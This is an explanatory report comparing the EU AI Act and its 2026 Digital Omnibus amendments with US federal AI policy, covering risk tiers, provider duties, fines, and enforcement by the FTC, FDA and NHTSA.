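# The EU AI Act and US Federal AI Policy: Two Approaches to Regulation and Their Effects on Developers and Workers

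## How Europe and the United States came to regulate AI differently

The European Union has a single law for regulating AI, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and covers all 27 member states. The United States has no equivalent law. Federal agencies apply older statutes to AI, presidents issue executive orders, companies sign pledges, and states pass their own laws.

Europe and the United States largely agree on what they are regulating. Both have adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Those principles define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the AI Act uses nearly the same words. They disagree about when legal duties should begin, partly because their political systems make different kinds of action easy.

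### How the EU makes a regulation

In EU law, "regulation" is a technical term for a law that applies directly in every member state, according to *European Union regulations*, a guide from the Union's official legal database, EUR-Lex. National parliaments do not have to pass their own versions, and a person can rely on the text before a national court. A directive, by contrast, sets a goal and leaves each country to write the law that reaches it. The AI Act is a regulation, so a company that sells hiring software in Spain and Finland is subject to the same act in both countries.

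Three institutions make such a law. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has the sole right to propose it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the draft, and both must agree to it. They usually reach agreement in closed negotiations with the Commission.

The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, traces the AI Act to a 2018 Commission strategy that included ethics guidelines but no new regulation. The Commission changed course after its expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society groups demanded binding duties, and some companies asked for legal certainty. It published its draft on 21 April 2021, and the law took more than three years to pass. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led the negotiators to add rules for general-purpose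 models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into products. European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, dates the political deal to 9 December 2023, Parliament's approval to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May.

Smuha identifies two motives for the Act. Existing law did not adequately cover harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission feared that member states would write their own AI rules and split the European market. The second motive supplied most of the legal basis, since Article 114 of the Union's treaty lets it align national laws for the sake of the internal market. It also explains why member states may not impose their own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, worried that this would block legitimate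 national policy. The final text leaves national labour law, collective bargaining and the right to strike untouched.

### The product-safety model

The Commission took the design from the EU's existing rules for toys, lifts and machinery. These go back to a 1985 Council resolution called the New Approach, which a 2008 reform turned into the New Legislative Framework. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts 29 directives of this kind, most of them for a single type of product.

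The method has four steps:

1. The law states essential requirements in general terms, for instance that a toy must not injure a child.
2. Private standards bodies, chiefly two called CEN and CENELEC, write the technical detail at the Commission's request. One toy standard covers trampolines and another covers chemistry sets.
3. The manufacturer checks the product against the requirements. This is the conformity assessment. Some products need an outside body for it, but in most cases the manufacturer does the work alone.
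4. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the Union.

Standards are voluntary in principle. If a manufacturer follows one, its product gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat it as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. The rules for medicines are much stricter, and a public authority examines each product before approving it. The product-safety model is instead based on the assumption that the manufacturer knows the product best.

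Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of the draft AI Act's wording came from the 2008 decision behind this framework, and Smuha calls the finished law "a product safety legislation at heart". In place of a trampoline's manufacturer, the Act has the provider, whoever develops an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and puts it on the market under its own name. An advantage of the borrowed design is that it does not depend on any particular technology. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define an "agent", a system that plans and carries out chains of actions with little human involvement, but that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system.

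The fit is worse in other respects, because product safety laws do not normally deal with discrimination or privacy. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Act's repeated references to fundamental rights as unusual for a law of this type. Someone has to turn those rights into technical specifications. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the real rule-making to happen in the standards bodies, where industry is well represented, consumer groups lack money and staff, and the European Parliament has no binding veto.

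Because the Act relies on standards, its timetable also depended on how quickly they were drafted. In 2021 the Commission expected the first AI standards in 2024 or 2025. By early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only one of the seven main drafts had gone through public consultation. The EU then amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, those in uses or products that the Act lists as dangerous, to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties are the most elaborate part of the Act, and as of December 2026 they do not yet apply to anyone. The stated reasons for the delay were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

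### Who can make rules in the United States

Power to regulate technology is spread more widely in the United States. Congress passes statutes, and federal agencies enforce them and write detailed rules, but only within the powers Congress gives them. The president directs the agencies. States can pass their own laws unless federal law overrides them, which is called preemption.

Congress has made little use of its power to regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defence bills. None gave any agency broad power over AI or banned any use of it. The most expansive, a 2020 act, organised federal research and coordination. As of early December 2026, Congress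 has passed no general AI law.

Deadlock is one explanation for US restraint in regulating AI. eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), a survey by the news agency AFP, points to a divided Congress and heavy lobbying by technology companies. But some of the restraint was deliberate. A bipartisan House task force studied AI regulation for most of 2024 and recommended a sectoral approach, in which the agencies and laws that already govern medicine, credit or employment also govern AI in those fields. It advised Congress to proceed in small steps.

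Presidents have filled part of this gap with executive orders, which are written instructions, mostly to federal agencies. An order can have the force of law, but its authority must come from the president's constitutional powers or from a statute in which Congress has delegated power (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Courts check this with a test from a 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, because the statute gave the president no authority to set tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*,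 2026).

A president can also revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defence, to make developers of certain powerful models report to the government on training and testing. This was a binding federal duty on leading AI developers, and it lasted until Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

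To postpone its high-risk duties, the EU needed a Commission proposal, which came in November 2025, and then the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). An American statute is also hard to undo, because repealing one takes a vote of both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. Neither kind of law is permanent, but a company planning several years ahead can rely more on a statute or an EU regulation than on an executive order, which may last only as long as the president who signed it is in office.

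The 2025 Congressional Research Service report cites a count of more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI, introduced in at least 48 states in the first four months of that year. Critics say a patchwork of state laws burdens companies. A similar fear of fragmentation helped produce the AI Act, and the EU responded by adopting common rules in place of possible national ones. Trump has pushed to block the state laws, but Congress has repeatedly refused to override them, as AFP reported in October 2026.

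### Precautionary and permissive regulation

People often describe the European approach as precautionary and the American one as permissive. Under precautionary regulation, a developer must assess and document a risky product before selling it, even if no one has shown that it causes harm. Permissive regulation lets the product go on sale and responds to demonstrated harm with fines, lawsuits or orders to stop. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance promised an American plan that "avoids an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

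The Congressional Research Service sets out the arguments for and against new AI rules. Opponents argue that agencies can deal with AI's risks under current law, that nobody can write good rules for a technology changing this fast, and that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Supporters reply that AI systems can fail in dangerous and unpredictable ways, and that a government that waits for complete information may act too late. The choice depends largely on whether a harm can be remedied afterwards, since a court can compensate a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejected but cannot reverse a death. Someone could reasonably want permissive rules for harms that can be remedied and precautionary rules for those that can't.

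Both labels mislead if taken to describe the whole system. Most uses of AI in Europe carry few or no duties under the Act. Smuha notes that systems outside its listed categories face no new requirements. A spam filter is a typical example. However, every provider and every professional user must support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the Digital Omnibus, the text in the Official Journal of the European Union adds that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Europe also acts after the fact, through data protection, consumer and product liability law, which still apply to AI.

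Under the "permissive" American approach, existing laws still prohibit companies from doing some kinds of harm. An employer who discriminates in hiring breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a program made the choice, and a federal agency can take that employer to court. Some American rules are precautionary. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews many medical devices before sale, including devices that contain AI. But under the sectoral approach, an agency can act only where a statute covers the harm. No federal statute requires developers of general-purpose models to test them before release, and the system of early government access that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary.

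### Main events, 2021 to 2026

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | EU | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 October 2023 | US | Biden signs his order on AI |
| 9 December 2023 | EU | Negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force |
| 20 January 2025 | US | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| July 2025 | US | White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
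| June 2026 | US | Trump orders a voluntary early-access system |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 29 September 2026 | US | Heads of AI companies sign a White House accord |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Ban on AI "nudification" apps starts to apply |

### Who counts as the left

"The left" here means social-democratic, green and socialist parties and politicians, together with the trade unions and campaign groups that work with them. In the European Parliament, these parties sit mainly in the Socialists and Democrats, Greens/European Free Alliance, and The Left groups.

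The United States has no exact equivalent. Its Democratic Party includes politicians who would fit into any of those groups and others who would sit with Europe's liberals or further right, while Bernie Sanders, the best-known socialist in the Senate, is formally an independent. European parties of the left want to keep or strengthen an existing law, while their American counterparts are mostly trying to pass a federal law or protect what the states have done in the meantime.

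Support for regulating AI does not closely follow party lines. Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission proposed the AI Act, is a centre-right German Christian Democrat. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September.

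## The European case: binding duties before harm occurs

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, which Article 3 defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on a longer list of high-risk ones, requires companies to disclose certain others, and leaves the rest alone. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The amendments of July 2026 change most chapters of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows them within the full text. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies when a company outside the EU runs a system whose output is used in the EU. The Act therefore covers an American firm that scores loan applicants for a French bank, even if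 the firm's servers are in Ohio.

The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses. It also exempts private non-professional use, laboratory work on a system before its release, and systems built only for scientific research.

### Banned practices

Article 5 began with eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added two more, on intimate images and child abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The Act now prohibits:

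- manipulative or deceptive techniques that push people into decisions likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
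- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions
- making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent
- making child sexual abuse material

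Most of these bans have conditions. Police may use live identification to search for abduction victims and missing persons, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. Police can use these exceptions only in member states that have passed a law allowing them.

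A provider breaks the ban on intimate images by selling a system made to produce them, or one that predictably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Misuse alone therefore does not make an image generator illegal. The recitals, or explanatory notes, of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give content filters and training a model to refuse as examples of safeguards. A professional user breaks the ban only by intentionally making the material.

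### How a system becomes high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws. An AI system that is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law also requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that reads scans for signs of cancer will often qualify because it counts as a medical device. Since the Omnibus, software that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

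Annex I of the AI Act lists products in two sections. The Act's duties apply directly to AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and the other products in Section A. For cars, trains, aircraft and the other products in Section B, which now includes machinery, lawmakers write equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules.

Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area. In education, these include deciding admissions, marking work and detecting cheating in exams, but not timetabling.

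A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. Article 6(3) grants this exemption where the system does one of the following:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
2. It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, for example a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the human judgement.
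4. It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating a file.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's work, finances, health, behaviour or similar traits. Many uses in Annex III consist of evaluating individuals, so this limit rules out much of what the exemption might otherwise allow. A program that files applications by date can use the exemption, but not if it also ranks the applicants.

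Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, but they don't need an authority's approval. This is a weakness, because providers benefit from interpreting the exemption generously. Authorities can at least see in the database which companies have claimed it, and can demand their written assessments. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

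### What providers must do

The central duty is risk management, which Article 9 describes as a process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of normal use, estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and account for what it learns from systems already on the market. It must design risks out where technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give users information and training where needed. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

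Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect, and as free of errors as possible. Providers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and correct them. This sometimes requires sensitive information such as ethnic origin, which data protection law normally restricts. A new Article 4a lets providers use such information under strict security when no other data would do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class.

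The system must also record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. The provider must document how the system meets the Act and keep this documentation for ten years. It must also give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks.

Article 14 makes human oversight partly a design requirement. The provider must build the system so that the person supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For systems that identify people by their biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

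Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum percentage for accuracy. The provider declares the accuracy it has measured, and buyers can compare that with what they need. Because words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave a lot open, the technical standards matter a great deal to companies trying to comply.

The provider must also run a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. If the product turns out not to comply, the provider must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it.

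### When providers may assess themselves

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers the system in the EU database.

Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue where standards are missing. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do the assessment. AI in Annex I products goes through the procedure set by the law for that product, so if a medical device already needs an outside check, that check will also cover its AI.

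A substantial change to a system triggers a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial, which allows for systems that continue to learn after sale.

Self-assessment relies on the provider's honesty, as critics rightly note, but the signed declaration makes the provider legally responsible for its contents, and authorities can ask for the evidence behind it. The Commission may also extend outside checks to other Annex III areas without a new law. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the extra work.

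### What deployers must do

Deployers of high-risk systems have a shorter list of duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it, and make sure any data they feed in is relevant and representative. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is endangering people or their rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a system from Annex III makes or assists decisions about them, and employers must inform workers before using such a system on them.

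Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain financial firms must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They describe whom the system will affect, what could go wrong, who will supervise it and how people can complain. They send the results to the national authority but do not have to wait for its approval.

Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider without having built anything if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

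### Classifying a credit-scoring tool

Suppose a software company sells banks a program that uses a person's income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. The program learned its method from past loans, so it fits the definition of an AI system. A fixed formula that people wrote by hand probably would not.

The ban on social scoring does not cover ordinary credit scoring, because repayment history is closely connected to lending. A lender that marked applicants down for their friends' social media posts could be much less sure of falling outside the ban.

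The program is high-risk under Annex III, whose list of essential services includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. The list does not cover software for detecting financial fraud or tools that rate companies. Annex I does not apply because the program is not part of a regulated product. The provider cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, even if a bank employee makes the final decision and treats the score as preparation, because the program evaluates a person's economic situation, which is profiling.

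The software company may assess the tool without an outside body. It might discover that young people and recent immigrants hardly appear in the old loan records, and that their scores are unreliable. It would then have to find better data or correct the bias, and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions.

The bank must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27 names credit scoring along with life and health insurance. It must then tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it refuses someone a loan based on the score, that person can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can also complain to the national authority, but the Act does not entitle them to the loan.

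None of this applies until 2 December 2027. If the company lawfully sells the tool before that date and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to the tool afterwards either. This exemption also covers other copies of the same model, even if banks buy them later.

### Transparency duties and the uses left free

Article 50 requires disclosure where AI could deceive people, whatever the system's purpose. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for satire and art. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person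 has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect them. The Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. The Omnibus gave generators already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks.

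A system can have both high-risk and disclosure duties, as a chatbot that decides who gets a public benefit would. Neither set of duties applies to a program that forecasts a shop's stock, recommends songs or controls characters in a video game, though its makers can adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

### Rules for general-purpose models

A model that can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions has no single use to classify. The Act therefore regulates the model itself, separately from the products that other companies build with it. Under Article 53 every provider of a general-purpose model must:

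- document how it trained and tested the model
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers that release a model openly, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model presents systemic risk.

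Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance to public health or security. Such harm can spread through all the products that use a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to perform that many.

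Articles 51 and 52 allow for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before the model is finished, when abilities are harder to measure.

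Providers of systemic-risk models have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, and those that do not follow it must show compliance another way.

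### The powers of the AI Office

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them, through the AI Office, only since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can demand documents and question a provider about its safety testing. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or hire independent experts to do so. It can require the provider to give access to the model for this evaluation, including the source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can send the Office formal warnings. In serious cases the Commission can request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the European market, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

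The Omnibus expanded these powers by making the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A typical example is a chatbot from a company that trains its own models. The office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, as well as many systems used in policing, banking and the courts.

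For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. A company that obstructs it risks penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. If a national authority asks the office to look into a case, the office must say within four months whether it will act. How much the office can use these powers in practice depends on staffing. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the recitals that the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical experts, but left funding to the EU's budget process.

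### Fines

The Act sets maximum fines, either as a fixed sum or as a share of worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Ceiling | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Duties on high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
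| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | The Commission |

The limit is normally the higher of the two figures. News reports tend to quote 7%, which applies only to banned practices. A model developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for failing to assess systemic risks, and up to €700 million for selling a system that Article 5 prohibits.

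Small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure under the first three rows. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that neglects its duties on a high-risk system risks a fine of €300,000, not €15 million. The Omnibus extended this rule to companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, except for banned practices.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and why

The high-risk duties were supposed to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

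| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on intimate images without consent and on child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |
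| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems used by public authorities |

The EU delayed these duties mainly because the standards were late. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what phrases like "sufficiently representative" require, and the European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason.

Businesses pushed in the same direction. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The official text mentions only "consultations of stakeholders", but several changes match what companies wanted, including lighter duties on staff training, simpler paperwork for smaller firms and fewer overlaps with product safety law. By August 2027 the Commission must also decide where existing product laws protect people well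 enough to replace particular duties in the Act. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered by itself. The standards were late, which gave the companies an argument that even supporters of the Act found difficult to answer.

The amendment postponing the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the products in Annex I held it up, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies that had waited were better off than those that had spent money preparing on time.

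According to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the Act keeps its risk-based approach, and the main changes concern deadlines and the division of work between authorities. The delay still has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance.

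### The case for rules in advance

When the EU was drafting the Act, most regulators elsewhere were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations. Smuha contrasts these with the EU's decision to make its rules binding. Defenders of that decision give three main reasons for it.

The most important argument for binding duties before harm occurs is that they protect people's rights. Someone who is refused a loan because of biased software usually doesn't know it, and the bank may not know either. Lawsuits after the event work badly when victims cannot see the harm, and a flawed program can repeat its mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. The Act requires the provider to look for bias beforehand. It also requires the logs, documents and explanations that a person would need to bring a case later.

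Defenders also argue that companies benefit from knowing their duties before they invest. A developer can check whether its product is on the list and, once standards exist, follow them. General laws on discrimination or negligence offer less guidance, because a company may only learn what they require when a court rules against it. This is currently the weakest part of the case, because the standards are still missing and the EU changed the start date a week before it arrived.

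The Act also supports the single market, since a provider that has completed one assessment can sell in all 27 member states. Those states may still set stricter limits on remote biometric identification, and national authorities could interpret the same words differently, a risk the Omnibus recitals acknowledge. Even so, one set of rules is easier to follow than 27, and small companies without lawyers in every country benefit most.

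### Whether a fixed list ages too quickly

Opponents object that a list of dangerous uses will always be out of date, missing harmful new products while still burdening companies over dangers that have passed. The Act's history partly supports this objection. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and the 2024 text did not ban "nudification" apps.

Annex III lists uses of AI rather than techniques. Credit scoring is high-risk whether the software uses simple statistics or the latest language model, so better technology does not make that entry obsolete.

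The Commission can also update the list without a new law. Article 7 lets it add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed. It has to consider how much people depend on the outcome, how much more power the deployer has than they do, and whether the damage can be reversed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can use the same procedure to adjust the 10^25 threshold as chips and training methods improve.

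This power covers only the eight areas, however, and a companion chatbot that encourages lonely people to depend on it falls outside them. Disclosure duties apply to it, and in extreme cases so does the ban on harmful manipulation, but classifying it as high-risk would take a full amendment. The ban on nudification apps shows that the EU can amend the Act in about a year when a suitable bill is already under way, but without one it would probably take longer. The objection is therefore much stronger for new areas of life than for new techniques.

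The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, and Annex III does not list general office work as a high-risk purpose. But if a small bank tells an AI agent built for almost any office task to evaluate loan applicants, the bank has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25, with all the duties on testing, data and documentation. The original developer must help the bank unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank would still receive the general information that model providers must give companies building on their models, but that may not be enough to test the agent for bias against particular groups of borrowers. A bank that could not do the tests would have to stop using the agent for loans.

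## The American federal case: existing agencies, executive orders and pledges

An American bank that used an AI agent to evaluate loan applicants would have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits and entitles anyone refused credit to the specific reasons. The act applies whether a clerk, a formula or an AI agent made the decision. Federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act's provider, so the bank would take on no new legal role by using the agent. The AI Act's right to an explanation will not apply to lending until December 2027.

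Defenders of the American approach cite laws like this one to argue that most of the harm AI could do is already illegal. They also argue that agencies with long experience of lending, medicine or cars are better at preventing that harm than a new AI regulator would be. These agencies' powers are the oldest part of federal AI policy and the hardest to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that policy as a mixture of existing agency powers, voluntary testing and partnerships with companies.

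### The Federal Trade Commission and the "robot lawyer"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, enforces a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. It does not have to prove intent, and the same test applies to software as to other products.

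DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its program's work matched a human lawyer's, and had not employed lawyers to check it. DoNotPay settled, and an order that became final in early 2025 required it to pay $193,000, write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming to match a professional unless it had evidence.

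The FTC needed neither a new law nor a technical standard for legal chatbots to act in this case. But it acted only after customers had paid, and the sum it obtained was small. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, although it can seek more than $50,000 for each later breach of an order.

### The Food and Drug Administration and an eye test

The United States also has a long history of risk-based regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk since 1976. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff upload photographs of the patient's retinas to the software, and the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in twelve months.

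The manufacturer had to supply evidence before it could sell the device, so it tested IDx-DR on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA judged this good enough for a screening tool, and the conditions it set for IDx-DR became requirements for later, similar devices. Since 2022 the law has also let manufacturers get planned software changes approved in advance, much as the AI Act does.

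Few AI devices go through a study like this. Most reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. The FDA's authority also depends on what the maker intends the product to do. The agency normally does not regulate a general chatbot that answers medical questions if the company does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment.

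### The road-safety regulator and a driverless taxi

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards and can sell them without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but also hit her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change their software, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.

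The reporting duty worked here because a statute and penalties backed it. Still, it was California's motor vehicle department that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, by suspending the company's state permits three weeks after the crash.

No agency has a comparable role for a general-purpose model before someone turns it into a product. The FTC can act if the developer lies to customers about the model, and prosecutors can charge a criminal who uses it to break into a hospital's network. But no federal statute requires the developer to find out beforehand how much the model would help with such a crime. The government has instead relied on guidance, executive orders and pledges.

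### The NIST framework

The main guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies, published it in January 2023 at Congress's request. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who in the organisation is responsible for AI risks and how much risk it will accept.
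- **Map:** describe the system's purpose, the people it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system for accuracy, safety, security, privacy and harmful bias.
- **Manage:** rank the risks, act on the worst, and keep watching after release.

A lender using the framework for a credit-scoring tool would name a responsible executive, identify applicants with little borrowing history as a group at risk, compare error rates between groups, and decide whether to correct the tool or drop it. Article 9 of the AI Act requires much the same steps, but under the framework the lender may skip any of them, sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and does not have to send the results to anyone.

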